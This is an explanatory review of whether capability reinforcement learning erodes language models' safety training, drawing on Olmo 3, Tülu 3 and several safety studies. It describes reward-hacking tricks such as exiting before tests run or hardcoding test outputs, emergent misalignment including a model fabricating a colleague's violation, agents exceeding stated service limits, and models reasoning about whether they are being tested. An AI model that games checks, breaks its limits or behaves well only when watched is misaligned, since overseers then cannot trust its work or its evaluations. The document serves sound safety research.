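# Does capability reinforcement learning wear away a model's safety training?

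## How models are trained, and what counts as erosion

A large language model is a neural network that produces text one token (a word or piece of a word) at a time. Billions of numerical weights determine what it produces. Developers set those weights in stages, each starting from the weights the previous stage produced. Some stages are safety training, which teaches the model to refuse harmful requests, be honest and respect limits on what it may do. Other stages build skill, mainly through reinforcement learning (RL), in which the model attempts a task many times and training strengthens the behavior that earned a reward. RL on coding, mathematics or the use of software tools is called capability RL. Safety training and capability RL change the same weights, so either can in principle undo the effects of the other. People in AI safety mostly worry that long capability RL wears away a model's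 earlier safety training.

### The stages

Pretraining comes first and uses the most data. The network learns to predict the next token across trillions of tokens of web pages, papers and code. This produces a base model, which continues a text but does not reliably answer a question. Most developers keep the details private, but the Allen Institute for AI, a research nonprofit in Seattle, publishes its data, code and checkpoints (copies of the weights saved during training), so the proportions are easiest to see in its models. *Olmo 3* (Ettinger, Bertsch and colleagues, 2025) describes a model with 32 billion weights that was trained on 5.5 trillion tokens of general text, then 100 billion tokens richer in maths, code and instructions, then another 100 billion with many long documents. These three stages took about 47 of the 56 days between the start of training and the evaluation of Olmo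 3 Think 32B, the first reasoning model built on it.

Post-training turns the base model into an assistant. In supervised fine-tuning (SFT), the model trains to reproduce example answers to example prompts. Next, in reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), people compare pairs of answers, a second network (the reward model) learns to predict which answer people prefer, and RL trains the language model to produce answers that the reward model scores highly. Many open recipes, including Olmo 3's, instead use direct preference optimization (DPO), which takes less compute. It trains on pairs of better and worse answers, without a reward model or an RL loop.

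The last stage in these recipes is RL on tasks that a program can check. Lambert, Morrison and colleagues (2024) named this method reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR) in *Tülu 3*, an earlier recipe from the same institute. As *OLMo-Detect* (2026) defines it, RLVR differs from RLHF in using a fixed, rule-based verifier instead of a learned reward model. For a maths problem, the verifier compares the final answer with the known one, and for a program, it runs tests. The reward is outcome-based, meaning that it depends on the checked result and not on how the model reached it.

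### One step of outcome-based RL

Suppose the task is to write a function that returns the median of a list, and the developer has a set of tests for it. The model writes several different answers to the same prompt. *WildTrace* (2026), a study of training-data detection that ran this kind of RL on a smaller Olmo 3 model, used groups of eight. The verifier runs the tests on each answer. In the all-or-nothing version of the Olmo 3 code verifier, an answer that passes every test gets a reward of 1 and any other gets 0. (Ettinger and colleagues also tried paying out the percentage of tests passed.) The training then computes an "advantage" for each answer, which is its reward minus the average reward of its group of G answers:

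$$A_i = r_i - \frac{1}{G}\sum_{j=1}^{G} r_j$$

If three of the eight answers pass, the group average is 0.375, so each passing answer has an advantage of +0.625 and each failing one −0.375. The update raises the probability of every token in the three passing answers and lowers the probability of every token in the other five. A cap discourages overly large updates. With the settings in *WildTrace*, making a token in a passing answer more probable stops improving the training objective once the token is 1.272 times as probable as before. If all eight answers pass or all eight fail, every advantage is zero, and the Olmo 3 code drops the group because the model can't learn anything from it. The process repeats on other tasks. The first Olmo 3 Think 32B, the version that writes out its reasoning before it answers, trained for 750 steps, and its successor, Olmo 3.1, trained for 2,300.

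The reward applies to the whole answer. If a passing answer contains a misleading comment, or the reasoning before it (the chain of thought) discusses a shortcut, the update makes those tokens more probable along with the working code. The reward also doesn't measure anything the tests leave out. Ettinger and colleagues saw a harmless example of this. When they trained only on prompts with checkable formatting constraints, the model got better at obeying constraints and worse at general chat. Mixing in chat prompts, which a second language model graded for quality, kept both scores up.

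Some recipes penalize drift from the start model, which is the model just before RL began. Lambert and colleagues kept such a penalty, while Ettinger and colleagues dropped it to allow freer updates and reported that training stayed stable.

### How small the safety part is

The table gives the post-training data for the 32-billion-weight Olmo 3 Think model, with the safety categories added up from the published lists.

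| Stage | Examples or prompts | Safety part | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Supervised fine-tuning | 2,253,916 | 86,224 | 3.8% |
| Preference tuning (DPO) | 200,000 | 11,881 | 5.9% |
| Reinforcement learning | 104,869 | none listed | 0% |

The RL prompts cover maths, coding, instruction-following and general chat. The number of prompts understates the size of this stage, because the model answers each one several times and its answers average more than 10,000 tokens. The extension that produced Olmo 3.1 ran for 21 days on 224 GPUs, over twice as long as all of the original post-training. Safety made up a larger share of the data for Tülu 3, at 110,983 of 939,344 SFT prompts, or about 12%.

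The safety data mostly teach models to refuse. They contain requests that a model should decline, including direct requests for harmful help and jailbreaks, which are prompts that disguise a harmful request to get it past a refusal. DeepSeek R1, another developer's reasoning model, generated the example answers for the SFT stage of Olmo 3 Think. The DPO stage contains less safety training than its 5.9% suggests. Ettinger and colleagues built every pair by taking the preferred answer from a large Qwen model and the rejected one from a tiny Qwen model, so even the safety prompts taught the model to answer like the stronger model, which is not quite the same as teaching it to refuse.

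None of this covers whether a model stays honest under pressure or interferes with a monitoring system. Commercial developers train for some of these behaviors, but they publish little about their data, as Lambert and colleagues complain. Evidence from open models is therefore mainly about refusals.

The order of safety training and capability RL also varies. In Tülu 3 and Olmo 3, the safety data came before the RL. A developer can also mix safety prompts into the RL, with a grader that scores refusals and honest answers, or leave safety training until afterwards. Part of the capability RL for o3, an OpenAI reasoning model, came before its safety training. Some researchers add a stage between pretraining and post-training, called alignment midtraining, in which the model trains on documents about how an AI should behave. The order matters because capability RL can only erode safety training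 that has already taken place.

### Reward hacking and emergent misalignment

Suppose that one of the three passing answers in the median example computes no median at all. Its code exits the program before the first test runs, so the test script ends without an error and the verifier records a pass. That answer earns the same +0.625 as the two that do compute the median. This is reward hacking, which means getting the reward without doing the task as intended. Another common version looks up the inputs that appear in the tests and returns the expected outputs, so it works only for those inputs. Both tricks appear in the RL environment that Jose and Stastny built at Redwood Research, an AI safety research group, for *Shallow Beliefs* (2026). An environment with such loopholes is called hackable, and the same environment with the loopholes closed is called robust.

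A model that exits early from a test script harms nobody by doing so, but the habit may bring wider misbehaviour with it. Emergent misalignment is broad misbehaviour in unrelated situations after training on one narrow kind of misbehaviour. Jose and Stastny trace it to a 2025 experiment in which Betley and colleagues fine-tuned a model to write insecure code without disclosing the flaws. The model then gave harmful or deceptive answers in conversations unrelated to code. Later experiments produced a similar effect through reward hacking during RL.

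### Four things that "erosion" can mean

People who say that capability RL erodes safety may mean quite different changes, and a model can show one of them without the others.

A drop in refusals of harmful requests is the easiest kind of erosion to measure. Testers send the model a fixed set of harmful requests and count how many it refuses. Lambert and colleagues averaged six such benchmarks, using a classifier to judge whether each reply was a refusal. A good suite also checks whether the model refuses harmless requests. XSTest, one of the six, combines 200 unsafe prompts with 250 harmless ones that only sound unsafe, so a model that refuses everything scores badly.

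Refusal benchmarks cannot detect an increase in cheating on tasks, because the cheating involves no harmful request. For example, a user asks for working code and gets code that passes the tests without working.

Emergent misalignment is a change towards broader deception or sabotage. Jose and Stastny test for it with staged scenarios. In one, the model plays a trading assistant and learns that its programme will expand if one more human portfolio manager is caught breaking the rules. They then check whether it fabricates a violation. In their results, learning to cheat did not always bring this broader change. They trained Meta's Llama-3.3-70B-Instruct on hackable coding tasks, and models that learned to hack became more misaligned on the scenarios. In other runs, they added an instruction during training that said hacking was acceptable there (inoculation prompting). Those models also hacked,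 but scored about the same on misalignment as models that had never learned to hack.

A model's good behaviour may also come to depend on whether it thinks it is being observed. It might refuse, code honestly and leave its colleagues alone when a prompt looks like a test, and behave differently otherwise. This is the hardest kind of erosion to detect, because every measurement is itself a test. *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* (2026) compared an early and a late RL checkpoint from the o3 line and found signs of reward-seeking in both. Metagaming, which is reasoning about how one is being graded or watched, became more common along the same line. The study therefore predicted that visible signs of reward-seeking in a model's answers and reasoning could level off or even fall with training while the underlying disposition grew. When a prompt set a grader's preferences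 against those of OpenAI's leadership, GPT-5.5, a later OpenAI model, considered in its reasoning whether the prompt was a trap. If a model suspects it is being tested, good results on the other measures are weaker evidence that its safety training has held.

### The comparison that would show it

To show erosion, a researcher would measure a safety-trained model, train it further with capability RL alone, and measure it again on the same prompts. The experiment should also include a control, such as a second copy of the starting model that gets the same amount of RL on versions of the tasks that are robust to reward hacking. If both copies get worse, the cause is something about RL in general. If only the copy trained on hackable tasks gets worse, reward hacking is the more likely cause. Jose and Stastny used this design with several runs per condition. They needed the repeats because the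 misalignment scores of their ordinary reward hackers ranged from 0.25 to 0.36 between runs of the same recipe.

Erosion should be measured prompt by prompt as well as by average. For factual knowledge, *Mapping Post-Training Forgetting in Language Models at Scale* (Harmon, Hochlehnert and colleagues, 2025) separately counts the items a model got right before training and wrong afterwards, and the items that went the other way, because the two can cancel out in an average. Averages can hide changes in refusals too. When Tülu 3 8B went through RLVR, its average safety score fell from 87.2 to 85.5, but its score on one set of jailbreaks fell from 69.7 to 62.0, while its scores on XSTest and on plain harmful requests rose slightly. Item counts need a correction for random variation, because a model that refuses a given prompt half the time will appear to "lose" the refusal in a quarter of before-and-after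 pairs even if nothing has changed.

It also helps to test checkpoints during training. *Questioning Instrumental Convergence in RLVR* (2026), which followed one Olmo 3 model through its RL, points out that safety can rise and fall during a run in ways that comparing only the start and end would miss. Developers also choose the endpoint deliberately. Lambert and colleagues, for example, picked their final 8B checkpoint for its scores on maths and instruction-following.

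Published comparisons often fail to isolate the effect of RL on safety training, for one of two reasons. Some begin with a model that never had safety training. Ettinger and colleagues released a family of such models, Olmo 3 RL-Zero, which go straight from the base model to RLVR. If one of them answers a harmful request, that isn't erosion, because the model had no refusal training to lose. Other comparisons mix SFT with the RL. Many "reasoning models" get much of their training from imitating another model's reasoning, so a study that compares the finished model with its ancestor measures both effects at once. Harmon and colleagues deliberately pool SFT and RL because forgetting looked similar under both. That is reasonable for their question, but pooled results can't show what RL does on its own. The distinction between SFT and RL matters because *Breaking the Safety-Capability Tradeoff*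 (2025) claims that RLVR can improve reasoning without degrading safety.

Tülu 3 shows how much the choice of starting point can distort estimates of RL's effect on safety. Its 8B model scored 93.1 on safety after SFT, 87.2 after DPO and 85.5 after RLVR. Someone who compared the SFT model with the final one would attribute the whole 7.6-point drop to RL, but 5.9 points were lost during DPO, before RL began. The remaining 1.7-point drop is small enough that a second run might not reproduce it.

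## What theory predicts about reward and safety drift

The small drop in Tülu 3's safety score during RL could be noise or the start of a decline that longer training would deepen. A theory of how reward changes behaviour can help us judge which is more likely. *Breaking the Safety-Capability Tradeoff*, by Dongkyu Derek Cho and colleagues at Duke University and Amazon, provides one, with an exact formula for how much safety changes on a training prompt once outcome-based RL has converged.

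### The reweighting formula

Cho and colleagues treat a model as answering a prompt in two steps. It picks a path $r$, which is a pattern of reasoning or action, from a finite list, then writes its answer along that path. In the median-function task from the last section, "compute the median" would be one path and "exit before the first test" another. Each path has a success rate $g(r)$, the probability that an answer written along it earns the reward, and a safety rate $s(r)$, the probability that the answer is safe. The analysis assumes that training changes how often the model picks each path but does not change $g(r)$ or $s(r)$.

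Let $p_0(r)$ be the probability that the start model picks path $r$, and $p(r)$ the probability after training. RL with a penalty for drifting from the start model looks for the $p$ that maximizes

$$\sum_r p(r)\,g(r)\;-\;\beta\sum_r p(r)\log\frac{p(r)}{p_0(r)}$$

The first sum is the expected reward. The second is the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, which is zero when the two distributions match and grows as they become more different. The number $\beta$ sets the size of the penalty for moving away from the starting model.

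To solve this, give each path a weight $w(r)=\exp(g(r)/\beta)$ and let $Z=\sum_r p_0(r)\,w(r)$ be the start model's average weight. Because $g(r)=\beta\log w(r)$, the objective rearranges to

$$\beta\log Z-\beta\,\mathrm{KL}(p\,\|\,p^*),\qquad p^*(r)=\frac{p_0(r)\,w(r)}{Z}$$

Only the KL term depends on $p$, and KL is never negative, so the best choice is $p=p^*$. Training multiplies the starting probability of each path by a weight that depends only on its success rate, not its safety rate, then rescales so the probabilities add up to 1. A path that the start model never takes still has probability zero after training.

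The average safety after training is then $\mathbb{E}_0[s\,w]/\mathbb{E}_0[w]$, where $\mathbb{E}_0$ means an average over the paths of the start model. The covariance of two quantities is the average of their product minus the product of their averages, so subtracting the original safety $\mathbb{E}_0[s]$ leaves

$$\mathbb{E}_{*}[s]-\mathbb{E}_0[s]=\frac{\mathrm{Cov}_0(s,w)}{\mathbb{E}_0[w]}$$

The paper's main text states this as an upper bound on the size of the change, but the appendix proves an equality. The equality is more useful because it also gives the direction of the change. Safety falls if unsafe paths succeed more often than safe ones, because the covariance is then negative, and rises if unsafe paths fail more often.

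Cho and colleagues draw two conclusions. If safety and success are statistically independent across the start model's paths, the covariance is zero and safety doesn't change at all. If they aren't independent, the change still can't exceed the square root of the chi-squared divergence, another measure of how far the distribution has moved:

$$\big|\mathbb{E}_{*}[s]-\mathbb{E}_0[s]\big|\le\sqrt{\chi^2},\qquad \chi^2=\sum_r p_0(r)\left(\frac{p^*(r)}{p_0(r)}-1\right)^2$$

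### A worked example

Suppose a coding task has a loophole in its tests, and the start model solves the task honestly 30% of the time, tries honestly and fails 65% of the time, and cheats successfully 5% of the time. Both honest paths count as safe ($s=1$), and cheating counts as unsafe ($s=0$). With $\beta=0.5$, the two successful paths have weight $e^{2}\approx7.39$ and the failing path has weight 1. The average weight is $0.35\times7.39+0.65\approx3.24$, so the probability of cheating after training is $0.05\times7.39/3.24\approx11.4\%$.

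The table adds a harder task, with an honest success rate of 1%, and shows the results for both tasks as $\beta$ shrinks towards zero.

| Path | Easier task: start | $\beta=0.5$ | $\beta\to0$ | Harder task: start | $\beta=0.5$ | $\beta\to0$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Honest success | 30% | 68.5% | 85.7% | 1% | 5.3% | 16.7% |
| Honest failure | 65% | 20.1% | 0% | 94% | 68.0% | 0% |
| Cheating success | 5% | 11.4% | 14.3% | 5% | 26.7% | 83.3% |

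Before training, the model cheats equally often on both tasks, but training raises cheating far more on the harder one. As $\beta$ goes to zero, failures disappear, while the ratio of honest solutions to cheats stays the same. On the harder task, five out of every six successes were cheats before training, so the cheating rate approaches five in six. If a task is impossible to solve honestly, every success is a cheat, and in the limit the model always cheats.

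The group-based update from the last section works the same way. If only one of eight answers passes, it gets an advantage of +0.875, which is more than each passing answer would get if three passed. On the harder task, that single passing answer is five times as likely to be a cheat as an honest solution.

Closing the loophole reverses the effect. If cheating on the easier task always fails, its weight drops to 1 and its probability falls from 5% to about 1.7%. The covariance is now positive because cheating earns the reward less often than honest work. Training would leave the probability of cheating unchanged only if cheating attempts succeeded as often as honest ones, which here is about 32% of the time. Independence is therefore an odd assumption for a hackable environment, since a loophole matters because using it succeeds more often than honest work.

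The chi-squared bound is nearly uninformative in this example. On the easier task at $\beta=0.5$, safety falls by 0.064, from 0.95 to 0.886, while the bound allows a change of 0.94 on a scale from 0 to 1. On the harder task the bound is about 1.10, which is more than the largest possible change. The bound depends only on how far the distribution moved, not on which paths are safe, and most of that movement is the model learning to succeed. Subtracting the average safety rate before applying the same inequality tightens the bound on the easier task to about 0.21, which is still about three times the true change.

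### What happens without the penalty

In practice, $\beta$ is much smaller than 0.5. Cho and colleagues trained their models with a $\beta$ of 0.0001 or 0.001, which weights a sure success over a sure failure by a factor of at least $e^{1000}$. *Gradient Regularization Mitigates Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026) notes that the KL penalty slows training and may not improve results, and that recent recipes with rule-based rewards, including those for GLM-4.5 and Olmo 3, have dropped it. The columns for $\beta\to0$ are therefore the better guide to where long training leads.

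Shenfeld, Pari and Agrawal (2025), in *RL's Razor*, give a reason to expect the same limit without a penalty. They show that, of all the policies that always succeed, the closest in KL to the start model is the one you get by sampling from the start model and discarding the failures. They also prove that policy-gradient RL with a pass/fail reward converges to this policy if the set of distributions the model can represent meets certain conditions, including convexity. A neural network won't meet these conditions exactly.

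Real gradient steps could also make the split more uneven. If each path has its own adjustable score, a plain policy-gradient step raises the score of a successful path in proportion to how often the model already takes it, so the more common kind of success becomes even more common. Honest solutions would end above 85.7% on the easier task, and cheating would end above 83.3% on the harder one.

Keeping a model close to its starting point is a weak safeguard on a hard task that can be hacked, because among the output distributions that always succeed, the one closest to the starting model is mostly cheating.

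The prediction is worse for safety when the reward is graded. *Shortcuts and Boundaries* (Shen, 2026) studies tasks where the verifier measures the work correctly but breaking a rule lets the model do more of it. In one, an agent has a limited allowance of calls to an outside service and can finish more jobs by exceeding it. In Shen's setup, a compliant path can meet the basic goal, but some rule-breaking path earns strictly more than every compliant one. Under the formula above, the probability of a rule-breaking path with reward 1.0 grows by a factor of $\exp(0.3/\beta)$ relative to a compliant path with reward 0.7. This factor is about 1.8 at $\beta=0.5$ and about 400 at $\beta=0.05$. As $\beta$ approaches 0, the rule-breaking path takes all the probability, however rare it was at the start, as long as it wasn't absent.

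Shen's measurements fit this prediction. He trained Qwen3.5-4B, a small open model, on such tasks with the limits stated in the prompt. On the service-call task, the share of attempts that broke a rule and earned more than the best possible compliant reward rose from 12.5% to 70.8%. In a separate run, where only a quarter of the training tasks contained a conflict, this share reached 97.9% after 128 updates. Under the same theory, a fixed penalty on every violating attempt makes compliance the better choice once the penalty exceeds the gap between the best violating and best compliant rewards, but only for violations the checker can detect.

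### Where the theorem stops

The formula applies to each training prompt separately, as if the model could change its behaviour on one prompt without affecting any other. Real models use the same weights for every prompt, so an update on a coding task can change the answer to a request for help with a weapon. The theorem doesn't cover this effect. The KL penalty doesn't help either, because training computes it only on the training prompts.

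This limits what the no-drift result can explain. On an ordinary maths problem with a sound answer checker, almost every path is safe. The safety rate barely varies, so the covariance is close to zero, and the theorem correctly predicts that the model stays safe while doing maths. Cho and colleagues tested their models on harmful requests, found little average change, and took this as support for the theory. Those requests weren't part of the RL training, so the theorem doesn't apply to them and can't explain the measurements, though the measurements may well be right.

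The formula also describes fully converged training, and real runs can stop well short of that. One of the models that Cho and colleagues trained on maths scored 91.4% on GSM8K, a set of school-level maths problems, before RL and 90.4% afterwards. With $\beta$ so small, the optimal model would be close to perfect on the training problems. Because RL hardly changed this model, it is weak evidence about what happens when RL changes a model a lot.

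### How damage could spread to other prompts

The oldest explanation is forgetting, in which training on a new task changes weights that older abilities depend on, and those abilities get worse. Shenfeld and colleagues trained Qwen 2.5 3B on maths, science questions and tool use, then tested it on unrelated benchmarks. At the same level of new skill, the models trained by RL kept far more of their old abilities than those trained by SFT. The best predictor of the loss was the KL divergence between the old and new models on the new task, which explained 71% of the variation in the language-model experiments. *Retaining by Doing* (2025) found a weaker link, with a correlation of 0.52 between KL and forgetting. Shenfeld and colleagues attribute RL's advantage to the model learning from its own answers, which keeps each update near what it already does. They say they don't know why a larger shift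 on one task should disrupt others, or whether the pattern holds at the scale of frontier models. None of the benchmarks Shenfeld and colleagues used measured refusals.

Yan, Xu and colleagues (2025), in *When Thinking Backfires*, located neurons associated with refusing harmful requests in several open models and switched them off. The rate of harmful answers rose by 13 points, and maths accuracy fell by 18 points, compared with 7 when they switched off random neurons. So maths and refusals seem to draw on some of the same neurons. The researchers also fine-tuned eight models on GSM8K, and the rate of harmful answers rose by 5 points on average. Training on the same questions with a copying exercise in place of the reasoning had almost no effect. All the training was SFT, so the results show that learning maths can interfere with refusals but not how much RL does so.

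If forgetting is the main mechanism, erosion should appear even when every task is robust and the model never cheats. It should grow with the distance the model has moved and have no particular direction. Elcock, Shen and colleagues (2026), in *How LLM Task-Adaptation Reshapes Alignment*, report something like this for SFT. Across 60 combinations of model and alignment measure, 28 improved and 30 got worse, with an average shift of 5 points, compared with 1.5 points under RL. They suggest that early SFT updates interfere broadly with shared weights and that later updates are more specific to the task, which would explain why some behaviours partly recover. Forgetting could plausibly make a model less likely to refuse, but it's much harder to see how it could make a model start framing colleagues.

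The persona account explains that kind of change better. On this view, a model learns many characters from its pretraining text, and post-training selects one of them, the helpful assistant. *Reinforcement Learning Towards Broadly and Persistently Beneficial Models* (2026) describes a version called the Persona Selection Model, in which the effects of training on a narrow task spread when the training changes that character's traits. If dishonest characters cheat on tests, then rewarding that cheating makes the assistant more like them in every setting.

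So the persona account, unlike forgetting, predicts that two models could learn the same hacks with the same rewards and turn out differently, depending on whether they associate hacking with bad character. *Alignment midtraining for animals* (2026) cites an Anthropic experiment by MacDiarmid and colleagues in which training on documents that broke this association eliminated the wider misbehaviour. The earlier result from Jose and Stastny, that models told hacking was acceptable learned to hack without becoming more misaligned, also supports this prediction. However, Jose and Stastny also found that fine-tuning on synthetic documents did not stop the misalignment from spreading, so changing what a model associates with hacking may be harder than the Anthropic experiment suggests. The persona account also predicts that RL on robust tasks should do little damage, because honest work doesn't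 imply a bad character.

The third possibility is that the model learns to seek reward itself. Redwood Research's *The behavioral selection model for predicting AI motivations* defines a motivation as a pattern inside the model that favours actions expected to lead to a particular result. It uses this definition to predict behaviour, without claiming that the network contains a distinct mechanism for wanting things. *Physics of RL* states the basic principle that patterns correlated with high reward grow during RL. This is the reweighting formula applied to motivations instead of paths.

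The formula implies that training gives equal weight to a model that wants to do the task well and a model that wants reward if the task is robust, because both get the same reward. Redwood's post argues more generally that very different motivations can all produce behaviour that RL favours. On hackable tasks, the reward-seeker does better. It also does better than a model that has only memorized one trick, because it can look for a new loophole when the old one is closed. Redwood Research's *Fitness-Seekers* makes this distinction explicitly, classing rote habits, such as hardcoding the answers to faulty tests, as reward hacking, separate from the pursuit of reward itself.

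Unlike the other accounts, this one predicts that misbehaviour will depend on what the grader rewards. A reward-seeker should exploit loopholes it has never seen, change its behaviour when the prompt reveals how the answer will be scored, and behave well where good behaviour is rewarded. It has no reason to sabotage a colleague unless that would raise its score, whereas a dishonest persona might do so anyway. In a comment on *The behavioral selection model for predicting AI motivations*, the post's author argues that a model of this kind would probably act much the same in deployment as in training, and that its unwanted goals would be more limited than those of a model scheming for the long term. However, a safety test also has a grader, so a reward-seeker that recognizes the test would pass it.

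## Refusals before and after reasoning training in open models

Since 2025, several groups have counted the harmful answers that open models give before and after reasoning training, and their main results conflict. One group reports that outcome-based RL leaves safety intact, while another reports that reasoning training cut a safety score from 80% to 20%. Much of the conflict arises because the training runs started from different models.

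### What the average over start models hides

The most reassuring result comes from *Breaking the Safety-Capability Tradeoff*. Cho and colleagues took six models trained with RLVR and two trained with SFT, and paired each with the model it was trained from. Both models in each pair answered the same 1,418 harmful prompts from five datasets. I-BeaverTails supplied 1,000 of the prompts, and the rest covered hate speech, polarizing topics, physical safety and general harmful questions. A classifier from the HarmBench benchmark judged whether each answer was harmful, and another model scored its harmfulness from 0 to 4.

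On average across the pairs, RLVR lowered the share of harmful answers by 3.2 percentage points, and SFT raised it by 24.75 percentage points. The table shows the averages for each starting model, using the published HarmBench rates weighted by the number of prompts in each dataset. The changes are calculated from unrounded figures.

| Start model | Safety-tuned before? | Training | Harmful before | Harmful after | Change (points) |
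|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | No | RL on maths | 26.0% | 28.6% | +2.6 |
| Qwen2.5-Math-7B | No | RL on maths (GRPO) | 59.8% | 51.1% | −8.8 |
| Qwen2.5-Math-7B | No | RL on maths (REINFORCE++) | 59.8% | 39.4% | −20.4 |
| Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct | Yes | RL on code | 14.5% | 15.2% | +0.6 |
| Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct | Yes | RL on maths | 14.5% | 16.9% | +2.3 |
| Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct | Yes | RL on maths | 9.8% | 13.8% | +4.0 |
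| Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct | Yes | SFT (OpenThinker) | 9.8% | 25.0% | +15.2 |
| Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct | Yes | SFT (s1.1) | 9.8% | 44.1% | +34.3 |

Group relative policy optimization (GRPO) is an RL algorithm that compares each answer with its group's average, and REINFORCE++ is an alternative RL algorithm. The Instruct models are the versions developers tuned to follow instructions and refuse harmful requests.

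The pooled improvement comes entirely from the two runs that started from the maths model. That model gave harmful answers to 60% of the prompts before RL, so it had little safety to lose. The other four RL models became slightly more harmful.

It isn't clear that RL made the maths model more likely to refuse. On I-BeaverTails its HarmBench rate fell from 62.6% to 52.6% in one run and 38.0% in the other, but its 0-to-4 harm score barely changed, from 2.90 to 2.86 and 2.76. The HarmBench classifier doesn't count vague or very short answers as harmful, so a model can lower its rate by answering less clearly, without refusing more often.

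Cho and colleagues also give two different start models for the REINFORCE++ run, the maths model in one place and the 7B Instruct model in another. The maths model is more likely, because the trained model scored 66.2% on GSM8K, close to the maths model's 65.6% and far below the Instruct model's 91.4%. The pooled figure of −3.2 can also be reproduced only with the maths model. If the run had started from the Instruct model, its harmful rate would have risen by about 25 points and the RL average would have shown an increase.

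The published 95% confidence interval for the RL average runs from −4.1 to −2.3 points. It is narrow because it treats every answer as a separate observation, so it includes uncertainty from the choice of prompts but not from the choice of models. Treating the six pairs as the sample instead gives an interval of roughly −13 to +7 points, which includes a large improvement, no change and a moderate loss.

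Only the Instruct models can show erosion. It is clearest in the 32B model, whose harmful answers on I-BeaverTails rose from 99 to 157 out of 1,000, about four times the standard error of the difference. Its harm score, on a scale of 0 to 4, rose from 1.09 to 1.35. On the other four datasets together, its harmful answers went from 40 to 39 out of 418, so this model lost some safety on one kind of prompt. The 7B Instruct model went from 143 to 171 harmful answers on I-BeaverTails after maths RL, an increase that chance could explain, and to 149 after code RL. The code-trained model's harm score fell from 1.45 to 1.20. Each recipe was run only once, so the variation between runs is unknown.

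These losses are small, but RL also did little to improve the maths-trained models that had some safety tuning. It took the 32B model from 81.6% to 82.2% on MATH500, a set of competition problems, and from 13.3% to 16.7% on the 2024 AIME, a harder contest where that gain amounts to one extra question out of 30. The base and maths models, which had no safety tuning, improved much more, gaining 14 and 17 points on MATH500 in the GRPO runs. The data therefore don't include the case that matters, a safety-tuned model that RL makes much more capable.

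The same gap complicates the comparison with SFT. Both SFT models began from the 32B Instruct model, so their large safety losses are real before-and-after changes. SFT clearly did more damage here, but the SFT models also learned far more than the RL version did, reaching 92% to 93% on MATH500 and 53% to 60% on AIME. A fair test would compare the two methods at the same gain in skill, as Shenfeld and colleagues did for ordinary abilities.

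### Supervised training on worked solutions

Yan and colleagues used SFT to train eight open models on GSM8K and found that the share of harmful answers, those GPT-4.1 rated 3 or higher on a five-point scale, rose by an average of 5 points. The share rose by 14 points for Mixtral-8x7B, 11 for Mistral-7B and 9 for Qwen3-4B, but barely changed for OLMo2-1B, OLMoE and Qwen3-30B-A3B. Training on two other maths datasets raised the average by only about 1 point each. One of them, MATH401, consists of direct calculations that need no written reasoning.

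Yan and colleagues attribute the damage mainly to the style of the reasoning. They found recurring shortcuts in how models reasoned about both maths problems and harmful requests. A model might look for confirmation of its first answer without checking it, favour familiar options, or follow only part of the instructions. They had GPT-4o-mini rewrite long worked solutions to include these shortcuts, and made a second version without them. Training on the version with the shortcuts raised the rate of harmful answers in all eight models, by about 15 points on average. Training on the version without them lowered the rate in five of the eight, but Mixtral's still rose by 29 points.

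The two versions had similar lengths, so long reasoning alone doesn't explain the difference. The result also fits the persona account better than plain forgetting, since a habit of cutting corners spread. But GPT-4o-mini wrote both versions, and its edits may have changed other things in the text.

A model that answers a harmful request may still detect that the request is harmful. Yan and colleagues trained simple classifiers on the internal activations of Qwen3-4B that could tell harmful inputs from harmless ones whether or not the model was reasoning. Within the written reasoning, however, the classifiers could not separate cases where the model went on to refuse from cases where it complied.

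*Self-Jailbreaking*, a paper presented at the ICLR machine-learning conference in 2026, describes how a model can recognize that a request is harmful and still comply. After reasoning training on harmless data, models talked themselves into answering harmful requests in their chain of thought, for example by assuming that the user had a legitimate purpose that the prompt never mentioned. Adding a small amount of safety reasoning data to the training prevented this, which suggests that the models could still refuse but needed examples of doing so while reasoning. It also means that safety training has to accompany reasoning training, since the refusals learned earlier didn't carry over by themselves.

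### The 2026 audit

The fall from 80% to 20% comes from *Does Reasoning Preserve Alignment?* (Kini, Reddy and colleagues, 2026), which audits 15 open models with 1.5 to 14 billion weights. It groups the reasoning models by training method: SFT on reasoning traces, RL, or distillation, in which a small model learns to imitate a stronger one's outputs. Besides harmful requests, the audit covers toxic language, stereotypes, ethical judgements, leaks of private data, and questions about events after the model's training.

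The safety score is the share of harmful requests, from a dataset called HADES, that failed to get a harmful answer. The 60-point drop shows that the distilled models are much less safe than the Instruct models a user might otherwise choose. The test compared only distilled and Instruct models, so the drop contains no information about RL. It also doesn't show that training removed refusals the distilled models once had, because they weren't made from the Instruct models. DeepSeek made them by fine-tuning base and maths versions of Qwen and Llama on the outputs of its R1 model.

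The RL group has a similar problem, but the audit's figures allow a better comparison. Its 1.5B RL model, DeepScaleR, started from DeepSeek's distilled 1.5B model, which the audit also tested. The next table lists the three models in order. All figures are percentages except toxicity, which is scored from 0 to 100.

| Measure | Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct | Distilled 1.5B | DeepScaleR (distilled, then RL) |
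|---|---|---|---|
| MATH500 accuracy | 49.8 | 82.8 | 87.2 |
| AIME 2024 accuracy | 6.7 | 16.7 | 43.3 |
| Toxicity, neutral instructions | 11.9 | 23.3 | 23.6 |
| Toxicity, instructions forbidding it | 10.5 | 18.0 | 18.5 |
| Stereotyped answers, neutral instructions | 16.0 | 39.0 | 43.0 |
| Refusals of ordinary ethics questions | 0.0 | 49.8 | 46.4 |
| Private data leaked after examples of protecting it | 42.2 | 4.6 | 6.4 |

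Kini and colleagues compare DeepScaleR with the Instruct model and conclude that RL roughly doubled toxicity. But DeepScaleR was about as toxic as the distilled model, even though RL raised the AIME score from 5 questions out of 30 to 13. When the prompt contained examples that encouraged disclosure, the rate of privacy leaks did rise after RL, from 40.0% to 50.5%, though both rates are far below the Instruct model's 96.3%.

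This is some of the better evidence that RL can add a lot of skill with few side effects. However, it comes from one very small model that started with little of the Instruct model's safety tuning, and it doesn't cover refusals of harmful requests.

The audit's averages for RL need the same care. It reports that RL raised the rate of stereotyped answers under neutral instructions from 4.9% for the Instruct models to 14.4%, but the RL figure averages only three models. DeepScaleR scored 43.0%, while a 4B Qwen model and a 14B coding model scored 0.0% and 0.2%. The 4B model's toxicity score did rise, from 8.6 in the Instruct version to 35.7 in the Thinking version. But these are sibling releases with different post-training, so any part of either recipe could have caused the gap.

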